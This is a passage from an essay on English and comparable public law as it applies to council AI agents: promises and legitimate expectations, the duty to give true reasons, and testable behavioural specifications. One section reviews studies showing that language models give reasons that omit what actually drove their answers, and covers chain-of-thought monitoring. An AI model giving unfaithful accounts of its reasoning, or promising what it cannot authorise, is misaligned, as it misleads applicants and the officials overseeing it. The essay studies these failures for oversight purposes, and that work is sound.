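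Agents make the number of promises harder to control. An officer who misunderstands the policy might mislead a few dozen people before a colleague notices, but a mistake in an agent's prompt could lead it to make the same promise to 3,000 residents in a week. If each promise were worth £400, keeping them all would cost £1.2 million. A court would be more willing to let the council break 3,000 promises than one, even though the council would have misled far more people. Vitale reports a similar objection to the theory that the doctrine protects trust, since more people lose faith in a government that breaks a promise to a large group.

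Under *Bibi*, a decision may also be unlawful if the officer who makes it never sees what the agent told the resident, because the officer then cannot take the promise into account. DSIT states that GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat's questions and answers for 12 months, but that only GDS's AI team can look at them. A council that uses an agent to guide applicants would need to put the relevant part of the conversation in the case file.

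### Canada, Australia and Singapore

Canadian courts protect legitimate expectations about procedure but not about outcomes. In *Agraira v Canada* (2013), a Libyan man asked a minister to let him stay in Canada despite his past membership of an organisation in a banned category. The Supreme Court of Canada held that published guidelines had given him a legitimate expectation about how officials would process his request, and found that officials had followed that process. The guidelines could not entitle him to a favourable answer. A Canadian resident could therefore enforce an AI agent's assurance that an officer would read her letter, but not its promise of C$400.

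The High Court of Australia has largely abandoned the concept of legitimate expectation. In *Quin* (1990), it refused to hold a state government to its earlier policy on appointing former magistrates, because that would have let the courts decide how the government should use its discretion. In *Lam* (2003), immigration officials had told a man facing deportation that they would contact the person caring for his children, but did not. He lost because their failure had not deprived him of any chance to put his case.

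In the Australian case *WZARH* (2015), an asylum seeker expected an interview with the official who would assess his claim. A different official took over and assessed it without meeting him. He won, but the judges thought that discussing legitimate expectations distracted from whether the procedure was fair. An Australian court would therefore ask what the resident lost because of the agent's answer. If the agent told her not to send a bank statement and the council refused her for not sending it, she would have lost the chance to prove her case.

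Singapore's position is unsettled. In *Chiu Teng* (2013), the High Court accepted that a legitimate expectation could in principle bind a public body to an outcome, under strict conditions. One condition was that the body's statement must be unqualified. A disclaimer makes a statement qualified, so a warning like GOV.UK Chat's would defeat most claims. The Court of Appeal later declined to decide whether the doctrine was part of Singapore law, out of concern about the proper role of judges. In 2022, it gave effect to an expectation based on the Attorney-General's assurances about when he would prosecute men for gay sex, but it treated the case as exceptional.

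### The person wrongly told not to apply

All these claimants wanted the body to keep a promise, but someone whom an agent wrongly tells not to apply has no promise to enforce. If the agent tells the resident that she is not eligible because she has more than £1,000, she will probably borrow the money for the funeral instead of applying. She will then have no refusal to challenge, and the data protection safeguards for automated decisions will probably not help her either.

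If she discovers the mistake, she can apply late. A council with a broad discretion could still help her, although its budget for the year may be spent. She could cite *Bibi* to argue that the council should take the wrong advice into account, since the court there recognised that people lose opportunities when officials mislead them. For a benefit set by statute, the backdating rules may not allow payment for the months she missed, and a court could not override them, for the same reason it could not help Mrs Rowland.

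She could also seek judicial review of the advice itself, but she would normally have to start within three months, and she may not learn that the advice was wrong until much later. A negligence claim would face the uncertainty that Wong describes and would cost far more than the payment is worth. Her most realistic option is to complain to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation for bad advice. To complain, she needs a record of the conversation and some reason to suspect the agent was wrong.

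The council is unlikely to notice the problem, because people who do not apply do not appear in its figures on refusals, complaints or appeals. It could even mistake a fall in applications from people over the savings limit for a success. The council could find some of the people who did not apply by reading a sample of the conversations in which its agent told someone they did not qualify. It could also prevent much of the harm by having the agent explain that the limit is a policy, that officers can make exceptions, and that anyone may apply.

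## When must reasons be given, and can an agent supply them?

A resident can challenge a refusal, but if the council's letter gives no reasons, she may not know whether a challenge is worthwhile. She cannot tell whether the officer considered the funeral or stopped at the £1,400 figure. English law does not always entitle her to an explanation. Where it does, a language model can write a good one in seconds, but that explanation may not reflect why the council refused her.

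### When English law requires reasons

In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Carnwath confirmed in the UK Supreme Court that public bodies have no general common law duty to give reasons, but statutes and regulations often impose one. For example, a council must state its "full reasons" for refusing planning permission, and since 2014 a council officer who grants a permission or licence has had to record why. The data protection rules and Canada's Directive add rights to information about automated decisions.

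Fairness sometimes requires reasons even where no statute does. The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex Parte Doody* (1993), about prisoners serving life sentences for murder. After receiving a recommendation from the judges, the Home Secretary fixed the minimum time each prisoner had to serve. Lord Mustill held that a prisoner was entitled to know what the judges had recommended and why the Home Secretary had chosen the period he did. A prisoner who knew only the period had "virtually no means of ascertaining" whether the decision had gone wrong.

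The High Court soon set limits on this principle in a case about a dental college that had received a poor research rating. It ruled against the college, holding that fairness requires reasons if a decision affects something the law values very highly, such as liberty, or if the decision looks so odd that it calls for an explanation.

The courts have since become readier to find a duty to give reasons. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), a commentary on a Court of Appeal case, describes how a planning committee approved a football stadium on protected Green Belt land, against its officer's advice and without explanation. The court held that the committee should have given reasons. Lord Justice Sales thought that a council must justify departing from such an important policy. Lord Justice Elias was attracted to a wider rule, under which public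 bodies would give reasons "unless there is a proper justification for not doing so", but he did not adopt it. The commentary connects the decision with the duty to follow policy. If a body needs a good reason to depart from its policy, it makes sense to require it to state that reason.

None of these cases concerned a small welfare payment. The argument from policy would help someone with £900 in savings, because refusing her would depart from the council's policy. It gives little help to the resident with £1,400, because her refusal follows the policy. She has a better argument under *Doody*, since she suspects that nobody considered making an exception for her and cannot find out without reasons. The council might answer that it cannot write individual reasons for thousands of small claims. Elias accepted that giving reasons can be an undue burden, but that argument is much weaker for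 a council whose agent can draft every letter at almost no cost.

### How much must the council explain?

The usual standard for whether reasons are sufficient comes from the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter had lived for years in a mobile home on her own land without planning permission. An inspector recommended granting it, and the government agreed. The Court of Appeal thought the inspector's reasons insufficient, but the House of Lords accepted them.

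Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as it did, and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not deal with every point. They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker misunderstood a policy or made some other legal error, although courts should not be quick to find such a doubt. A claimant must also show that the poor reasons really harmed her interests.

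*Dover* shows that reasons can fail this test even when a decision is extensively documented. A developer wanted to build 521 homes in a Kent valley within an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty. In a report of some 135 pages, planning officers recommended allowing only 365, to protect the most exposed part of the valley. The committee approved all 521. According to the minutes, some members feared that a smaller scheme might not be viable and believed that screening could minimise the harm to the landscape. But the council's economic advisers had said the smaller scheme was viable, and its officers had said that screening would be largely ineffective. The members never explained why they disagreed. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, and the Supreme Court upheld that order.

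A hardship refusal is much simpler. Suppose the council sends the resident this letter:

> Thank you for applying for a hardship payment. We have carefully considered all the information you provided. Unfortunately, you do not meet our criteria and we are unable to help you on this occasion.

If the council has a duty to give reasons, this letter almost certainly breaches it. The resident cannot tell which criterion she failed or whether anyone read about the funeral. The words "do not meet our criteria" also suggest that the officer treated the policy as a rule without exceptions, so the letter could be evidence of fettering.

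It would not be enough to add that she has £1,400 and the limit is £1,000. That is more specific, but she knew it when she applied. Her whole case was that the money was already committed, and the council would still not have answered it. An agent that drafts letters from a list of criteria could easily make this mistake. An adequate letter might read:

> We have decided not to pay the £400 you asked for. We do not normally pay people with savings above £1,000, and you have £1,400. We can make exceptions. You told us that the £1,400 is for your mother's funeral next week, and we accept that. We have not made an exception because our separate funeral fund can pay up to £1,500 and you appear to qualify for it. We enclose the form. If the fund turns you down, please tell us and we will look at your application again.

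This takes about ninety words. It deals with the point that mattered, though not with everything she wrote, and she can check it. If the funeral fund closed last month, she can write back and say so.

### Can the council supply better reasons later?

A council may want to explain its decision properly once a solicitor writes in response to its first letter. The courts limit how far it can do so, and the Court of Appeal set out those limits in *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* in 1995. Mr Ermakov had moved from Greece and applied to Westminster for housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his story and got no reply. It then refused him on the ground that he had made himself homeless intentionally. After he went to court, an officer swore a statement that the real reason was that Mr Ermakov had accommodation available in Greece.

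The court refused to let the council rely on the new reason and quashed the decision. Lord Justice Hutchison said that later evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". A council may correct a typing error or clear up an ambiguous phrase. If it could replace its reasons altogether, officials would become careless about the originals, and courts would have to investigate whether the new ones were second thoughts. He was interpreting a housing statute that required councils to give reasons at the same time as their decisions, but courts have applied his approach more widely.

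The rule also offsets a disadvantage for claimants. Judges in these cases seldom hear witnesses, so they usually accept the public body's account of the facts. The UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) explains that, in return, judges hold the body to its formal record.

Courts sometimes accept reasons given after a decision. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a High Court case, an art student appealed against her second-year marks because examiners had not properly considered her circumstances, which included the deaths of her mother and grandmother. A committee spent a day and a half on her appeal, then sent a letter that did not address her main arguments. Three months later the head of the college sent a fuller letter, although the rules had barred him from sitting on the committee. The judge accepted the second letter after "considerable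 hesitation", because the committee's chairman had testified that it gave the committee's real reasons, the student's own solicitors had asked for clarification, and not much was at stake. The judge said he would be more demanding if a case affected important human rights.

A witness can also supply technical background. In *R (on the application of Sahota) v Herefordshire Council*, reported in Estates Gazette, the Court of Appeal allowed the council's ecology officer to explain advice about a cattle shed near the River Wye, because this clarified what the planning committee had known.

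The Upper Tribunal recognised in *Ellis* (The National Archives) that a council with no good explanation for its original refusal can reconsider the application and make a new decision. This may help the resident more than a court case would, provided that someone really does reconsider the application.

Sales thinks that courts should in principle be more willing to accept reasons given after an automated decision, since a system may have difficulty producing them immediately. He would still have courts examine those reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result. His concern about speed fits a system that only calculates a score, but the problem with a language model is that it can produce reasons instantly, at any time and in any quantity.

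If the council asks its agent for reasons six months after the refusal, the model will have no memory of the decision unless the system kept a record. Without one, it will read the file and write a plausible justification, much as a new officer might guess at the reasons of a colleague who has left. In *Nash*, the chairman could testify that the later letter matched what the committee had thought, but nobody could give that evidence for the model.

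### Canada and Australia

Canadian courts put more weight on written reasons than English courts do. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness can require them. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with four children born in Canada, asked to stay on humanitarian grounds. An immigration officer refused her without explanation. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent the notes of a more junior officer who had reviewed the file. The court treated those notes as the reasons for the decision. It then set the decision aside, partly because the notes gave the impression of bias against her as a single mother with a psychiatric illness.

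In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada considered an official's decision to cancel the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The court used the case to restate how judges should review decisions. Judges start with the reasons and ask whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the facts and the law. If the reasons have a fundamental gap, judges should not usually fill it, even if the result could have been justified. Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II* stresses that reasons must respond to what people said, because the court wanted decisions justified "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to it".

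The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly. In *Mason* (2023), it set aside an immigration tribunal's ruling on when violence makes a foreign national inadmissible on security grounds, because the tribunal had not addressed important legal points, including the risk of returning refugees to persecution. In a later case about a woman whose visa had expired, the court found three serious failures of justification, according to Mondaq's *Don't Just Do It, Justify It*. A Canadian court would probably not accept the resident's boilerplate letter as adequate reasons.

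In Australia, the duty to give reasons generally comes from statute rather than common law. In *Osmond* (1986), a public servant in New South Wales wanted to know why he had not been promoted. The High Court of Australia held that the common law gave him no right to reasons and that any general duty should come from Parliament. Parliament had already created a duty for many federal decisions. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a person affected can ask for a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons. The decision-maker normally has 28 days to provide it.

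*Wingfoot* (2013) is the most important Australian case for language models. It concerned a panel of doctors who had to give an opinion on a worker's injury. The High Court held that the panel had to explain in its statement the "actual path of reasoning" that led to its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see any legal error. The panel did not have to explain why it disagreed with other doctors. The court was interpreting a Victorian statute, but other Australian courts have drawn on the case. If that standard applied to the hardship payment, the letter would have to set out how the decision-maker actually reached the refusal, not just make a persuasive case for it.

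### Do a model's stated reasons match what drives its answers?

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing a text called a chain of thought. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for whether a person can follow the text and whether it covers all the steps needed, but expressly does not measure faithfulness. A chain of thought could therefore do well on both scores and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

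One way to test faithfulness is to plant an influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave ordinary-sounding arguments for the wrong answer.

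In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it.

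These experiments can exaggerate the problem, because they plant influences that a model might have no reason to discuss. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting any influences. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question, for example asking whether one river is longer than another and then whether it is shorter. Some models systematically answered yes to both and invented supporting facts each time. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on 0.04%.

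In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one. That method also gives the right answer, but the model had not used it.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor caught misbehaviour better when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. They judged leading models "generally—but not perfectly" open to this kind of check. However, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder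 to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, which makes that reasoning a less dependable record.

None of these studies tested benefit decisions, and most of the models are now old. The studies also examined reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A refusal letter is further removed from the decision-making, because the model writes it for the applicant after the outcome is settled. If the agent recommended refusal because the resident's letter was badly written, or because an earlier system had labelled her "likely ineligible", its refusal letter would very probably cite her savings instead.

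### People reconstruct their reasons too

A defender of the agent could reply that officials are no better at explaining their decisions. The 18th-century judge Lord Mansfield advised a colonial governor never to give reasons, since "your judgment will probably be right, but your reasons will certainly be wrong", according to the New Law Journal. Psychologists have found some support for his view. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

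In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the rest, they often explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

The defender could add that courts judge the text of a decision rather than the decision-maker's thoughts. This is largely true when the question is whether reasons are adequate. A judge who applies *Porter* or *Vavilov* reads the letter and asks whether it makes sense. A letter written by a model also serves some of the purposes that Elias listed in *Oakley*. The resident can understand it and use it to decide whether to challenge the refusal.

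Courts have always cared whether reasons are true. Westminster lost *Ermakov* because the reasons in its letter were "not the true reasons". In *Nash*, the judge had to satisfy himself that the later letter gave the committee's real reasons, and *Wingfoot* requires a statement of the actual path of reasoning. Courts accept stated reasons at face value because they presume that those reasons reflect what the decision-maker thought, and they abandon that presumption when the evidence is against it.

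The presumption was reasonable when only people wrote decisions. An officer who had not read the resident's letter could hardly write a convincing paragraph about her mother's funeral. Courts could therefore treat a good answer to someone's main argument as evidence that the decision-maker had considered it. In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court of Canada held that the presence or absence of such analysis is enough to settle whether the decision-maker did so. But an agent can write that paragraph for an officer who has never opened the file, so a good answer no longer shows that the officer considered the argument.

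Another purpose of giving reasons, according to Elias, is to improve decisions by focusing the decision-maker's mind. People who write reasons sometimes find that they cannot justify the decision they were about to make. A model's decisions may improve in a similar way if it reasons before it answers, but this benefit is lost if the council settles the outcome first and then has the agent explain it.

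### Whose reasons are they?

If the agent both decides the application and explains the decision, it is unclear whose reasons they are. A statute can treat a computer's decision as the minister's, as Australia's Migration Act does, but the minister has not thought about the case. This matters less with a simple decision tree, because the council can print the steps that produced the refusal. Older software might therefore satisfy *Wingfoot* more easily than a language model would. With a language model, the council has a letter and perhaps a chain of thought, but no official can confirm that either is accurate. The safest course would be to tell the resident that software decided her application, and to have a person decide it afresh if she objects.

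The law is much more permissive when an official decides and the agent only drafts the letter. In *Dover*, Lord Carnwath accepted that a committee which follows its officers' recommendation can normally be taken to have adopted their reasoning, unless something suggests otherwise. The court in *Baker* similarly treated the junior officer's notes as the department's reasons. An official who reads the agent's draft, agrees with it and signs it has probably adopted its reasons.

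The agent's draft may not match the officer's decision. Suppose the officer refuses the resident because the funeral fund can help her. The agent has only the outcome and the policy, so it writes that her savings exceed the limit. The officer skims the draft and signs it. The council has now given a reason that was not the officer's, and under *Ermakov* it may be unable to rely on the real reason in court, even though that reason was good.

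The opposite mistake is harder to detect. The officer never thinks about the funeral, but the agent, which has read the letter, drafts the ninety-word explanation about the funeral fund. The resident then receives an excellent explanation for a decision that nobody made properly. If she goes to court, the officer may sincerely defend the explanation as her own, as people did with the wrong photograph.

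A council could reduce both risks by having the officer read the application and type a sentence on why she is refusing it before the agent turns that sentence into a letter. The council would keep the sentence with the file. Courts are more suspicious of a later explanation when no record from the time of the decision supports it, so the sentence would also help the council if it needed to clarify the letter.

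If the official writes the letter herself, the reasons are her own, though they may still be poor. She may paste in stock phrases, as Canadian visa officers could with Chinook, or rely on an agent's summary that leaves out the funeral. But she can be questioned about what she wrote, and she has to think about the funeral to write about it. Writing the letter herself takes longer, so a council might reserve this for refusals where the applicant has asked for an exception.

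## Which of these duties can be written as tests?

A council could instruct its agent to consider every application on its merits, as the law requires of the officer, but nobody could test whether the agent had obeyed. A test needs something a person can observe, such as whether the agent passed on the resident's letter about the funeral. A behavioural specification states what an agent must and must not do in given conditions, precisely enough to test. Some of the duties on discretion, promises and reasons can be written as specifications quite well, others only in part, and a few not at all.

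### Can a legal rule be written in formal language?

The most precise specifications use a formal language, in which every expression has exactly one meaning. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, tried this on an EU rule that limits drivers to nine hours a day but allows up to ten hours twice a week. They wrote the rule as a two-line function that takes a list of a week's daily driving times and returns "true" if none exceeds ten hours and at most two exceed nine. A program called a proof assistant can then check a mathematical proof that the software meets the specification.

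Even this short rule was ambiguous in ordinary language. A driving period that starts on Sunday and ends on Monday could count towards either week, so whoever writes the software has to choose. The formal version removes the ambiguity and gives the same answer every time, but few citizens or officials can read it. Guintchev and colleagues add that mathematics cannot establish whether a specification matches what its drafters intended. They also say that a formal specification helps explain how software works, which they distinguish from giving someone the facts and legal grounds for the decision in her case.

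Their study expressly excluded discretionary powers, and the hardship scheme suggests why. The council could write "refuse if savings exceed £1,000" in a formal language and prove that its software always applied the rule, but this would also prove that the software fetters the council's discretion. The council could add an exception for funerals, but it could never list every fact that might justify an exception.

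The council can still test whether its agent passes on a reason for an exception, even if no one has defined in advance which reasons are good enough.

### The parts of a specification

Suppose officers decide every hardship application, but read the whole file only if the agent flags it. They decide the rest from the agent's summary. A specification for the duty to listen might then read:

- Legal source: the rule against fettering, as stated in *British Oxygen*.
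- Triggering condition: an applicant falls outside a limit in the policy and gives a reason for an exception.
- Required and forbidden behaviour: the agent must flag the application and quote the reason in its summary. It must not label the application ineligible.
- Observable evidence: the flag in the case system and the text of the summary.
- Threshold: the agent misses no more than 1% of such applications in a test.
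- Who acts on a failure: an officer reopens the case, and the manager responsible for the agent decides whether to suspend it.

This specification leaves open whether the resident should get the money, because a test that counted every refusal as a failure would measure generosity.

The evidence has to show what the agent did with the letter, because a record that it opened the file proves very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models the records of four invented public services, including a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city allocating a budget. The records contained problems such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. With open-ended instructions, the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, nine of the models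 mentioned at least one problem in 59% of runs and worked on one in 3.1%.

Most of these models were small or old, and a benefits agent would have clearer instructions. But clear instructions caused a different problem. When the models had to summarise the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half. Kozachek and Srivastava designed the test so that a public body can run it on its own records before buying an agent.

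The council chooses the threshold itself, since the law does not let a public body ignore even 1% of applicants. Anyone the agent misses can still challenge the refusal.

Shoosmiths considers four roles that London councils had identified for people: giving feedback while a model is in training, choosing tools through a governance board, correcting outputs in individual cases, and, for residents, reporting errors. A failed test calls for action by the governance board, and a failure in a real case also calls for someone to correct the output. If the specification names only a board that meets quarterly, nobody will reopen the resident's case until after the funeral.

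### Ten specifications

The table applies this format to ten duties. A duty is "testable" if a failure would be visible in the records and reasonable reviewers would usually agree that it was a failure.

| Duty and source | When | What the agent must and must not do | Evidence and threshold | Who acts on a failure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen to requests for exceptions (*British Oxygen*) | An applicant outside a limit gives a reason | Flag the case and quote the reason; never label it ineligible | Flags and summaries; at most 1% missed | Officer reopens the case; manager reviews the agent | Testable |
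| Follow the policy (*Mandalia*) | A document is missing and the policy says to ask for it | Ask for it; never recommend refusal before asking | Message log; no failures in 300 tests | Officer asks for the document | Testable |
| Depart only for reasons in the facts | Two applications have the same facts but different wording | Treat them alike | Paired results; no more differences than between identical applications | Manager changes the prompt or model | Testable |
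| Keep an open mind (*British Oxygen*, *Lavender*) | An officer decides a flagged case | Supply the full letter; the duty itself is the officer's | File reviews and interviews; no meaningful threshold | Head of service | Not testable |
| Make no promise without authority (*Flanagan*) | An applicant asks whether she will be paid | Explain that an officer decides; never promise money | Transcripts and action logs; no promises in 300 tests | Officer corrects the statement | Testable |
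| Take earlier promises into account (*Bibi*) | The agent has told an applicant something about her case | Copy that part of the conversation to the file | Case file; no omissions in 300 tests | Officer reconsiders the case | Partly testable |
| Break a promise only if that is fair (*Coughlan*, *Finucane*) | The council wants to go back on what the agent said | Refer the question; never settle it | No meaningful threshold | Council's lawyers | Not testable |
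| Give adequate reasons (*Porter*) | The agent drafts a refusal | Answer the applicant's main point; never rely on stock phrases | Two reviewers read each letter; both accept at least 95% | Officer rewrites the letter | Partly testable |
| Give the officer's true reasons (*Ermakov*) | An officer has typed why she is refusing | State that reason; never add another | Letter compared with her sentence; no additions in 300 tests | Officer corrects the letter | Testable |
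| Give the actual path of reasoning (*Wingfoot*) | The agent recommends a result and explains it | Give the reasons that produced the recommendation | Result changes when the stated reason no longer applies | Officer decides afresh | Partly testable |

The two duties that nobody can test depend on judgements made outside the agent. A council can check that its agent gave the officer the full letter, but testing the agent cannot show whether she read it with an open mind. A court ultimately decides whether it would be fair to break a promise.

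The duty from *Bibi* is only partly testable because the council can check that the promise reached the file, but not that the officer gave it proper weight. The adequacy of reasons is hard to grade because reviewers disagree. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a study of chatbots that must combine several of an organisation's policies in one answer, found that even strong annotators had difficulty judging the answers, and that estimates of the error rate varied with the kind of model that marked them. If a council uses one model to mark another's letters, it should have people mark a sample of the same letters and compare the results.

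The rule against delegation is missing from the table because it concerns who has the power to decide, not how the agent behaves.

### Building the test cases

The simplest test is a pair of applications that differ in one relevant fact. Two applicants each have £1,400 and a broken cooker, but one adds that the money is for her mother's funeral next week. If the agent flags neither application, it has overlooked the funeral. If it flags both, it may be flagging everyone over the savings limit, which would be lawful but would save officers no time. Testing only the funeral application would not reveal that second problem.

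Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant. The same facts could appear in a polished letter and a misspelt one, or under two names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Someone must check that the polished letter contains no extra facts. Because a model can respond differently to identical text, the council should also submit some applications twice without changes. If 2% of the identical pairs get different results but 9% of the polished and misspelt pairs do, the quality of the writing is probably affecting the outcome.

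A severity ladder has more steps. Suppose the fund normally pays no more than £500 and four people ask for £650 for a fridge. The first wants a bigger one, the second has a broken fridge, the third also has a baby, and the fourth keeps her son's insulin in it. The agent should never flag a greater hardship less often than a lesser one. The council does not have to decide which step first deserves a flag, so the test works even where reasonable officers would disagree. Models do not always behave this steadily. In one scenario used by DiSorbo and colleagues, the Claude models' refusal rate fell and then rose as the breach grew.

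To test how the agent handles unforeseen facts, the council needs cases from people who have not seen the prompt. Welfare advisers might suggest an applicant whose savings belong to a brother with no bank account, or one who must pay a court within days. Once a developer has used a case to improve the agent, its facts are no longer unforeseen, so the council has to keep some cases back and commission new ones.

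Tests for unauthorised promises should put the assistant under pressure. A tester might write that the undertaker needs a deposit today, ask for a simple yes or no, and then repeat the question twice. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar test. After a service outage, the agent must offer a customer a 30-day extension, then a 50% credit, and may refund up to $500 only if the customer declines both. The test checks whether the agent still offers the credit when the customer rejects the extension and demands a refund. It scores the agent from a log of its actions, so no model has to judge the conversation. A council could use such a log to detect an unauthorised award letter, but it would have to read the transcript to find a promise made in conversation.

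Finally, testers can check a stated reason by changing the fact behind it. If the agent recommends refusing the resident because a separate funeral fund will pay, they can run the case again with a note that the fund has closed. If the agent still recommends refusal but gives another reason, the first reason probably did not determine the result. Each reason may also have been enough on its own, so the testers should remove both. Even if the recommendation then changes, they have shown only that the result depended on those facts, not how the agent reasoned from them, so the duty in *Wingfoot* is only partly testable.

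### A fund with 40,000 applications

Suppose the hardship fund, with its normal limit of £500, receives 40,000 applications a year, and 2% of them, or 800, are exceptional, meaning they contain a reason an officer ought to consider for departing from the policy. If the agent identifies 90% of these, it flags 720 and misses 80. Officers then decide those 80 applications from summaries that present them as routine.

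The agent's overall accuracy would hide this problem. If it made no other mistakes, it would classify 99.8% of applications correctly. An agent that never flagged anything would still classify 98% correctly. The council therefore needs to know what share of exceptional applications the agent misses.

It also needs to know how many ordinary applications the agent flags. If it flags 5% of the other 39,200, officers receive another 1,960 files. They would have 2,680 to read in full, of which only 27% would be exceptional. At fifteen minutes each, that is 670 hours of work a year. A council could miss fewer cases by having the agent flag more applications, but officers would then have less time for each.

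Now suppose the agent passes 300 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

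(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the agent passes all 300 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/*n*, or about 1% (0.99% exactly). If the true rate were higher, the agent would pass all 300 less than one time in twenty. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 tests without a failure, according to a calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) for software that reads financial documents.

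The number of people the 1% represents depends on where the 300 cases came from. If the council drew them at random from all 40,000 applications, only about six would be exceptional, and the agent could be missing 1% of all applicants, which is 400 people, or half of everyone with an exceptional case. If all 300 were exceptional, the limit would be 1% of the 800 exceptional applications, or eight people a year.

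The agent in this example, which spots 90% of cases, would almost certainly fail the second test because it would miss about 30 of the 300. From that result, the council could estimate a true miss rate of roughly 7% to 14%, or 56 to 112 people a year.

### When 3/n is wrong

The formula assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the agent will meet. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. Zhao compares the first to driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, and the second to a driving exam. A council needs both kinds of test, but it cannot estimate a failure rate from difficult cases unless it corrects for how rare they are. The number of faults is also a poor guide to reliability. In a study of nine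 IBM software products, about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

The sample can also be unfair to particular groups. If the council takes its test cases from last year's online forms, it learns little about how the agent treats people who apply through a hostel worker or write in a second language. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tested small models on school mathematics, found that failures were systematic rather than evenly spread. An agent could therefore pass 297 tests on letters in fluent English and fail on nearly all others. If the remaining three of the 300 tests used other kinds of letter, passing them would be weak evidence that the agent handles those letters reliably.

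The tests must also be independent. Running 30 applications ten times each does not give 300 independent tests, because an agent that interprets a letter correctly once will probably do so again. In the worst case it gives only 30, and the upper limit is about 10%. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a study of repeated tests on programming problems, in which pooling all the runs made the margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. Ten rewordings of the same funeral letter would cause a similar difficulty.

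Developers can invalidate the result by correcting the prompt after each failure and rerunning the same tests until the agent passes. *READY or Not* (2026) avoids this by setting the threshold at which a system handles a case itself before testing the system on 375 held-out cases. It also separates the cases the system handles from those it sends to a person, for which the paper has to assume a success rate. A council should be similarly careful about counting every flag as a success, because a flag shows only that the officer received the letter. The council would need to study her decisions to learn what she did with it.

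Lastly, somebody has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the same 3/*n* formula to drug trials but first considers how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summaries will not find any reasons those summaries leave out.

### How well do agents follow written policies?

A council cannot yet choose an agent from a ranking of how lawfully agents behave. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. It looked for realistic public sector tasks that form part of a larger process, and for results on cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria, and only 1.9% of the papers reported any measure of fairness.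 Eight benchmarks covered a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, logistics and security.

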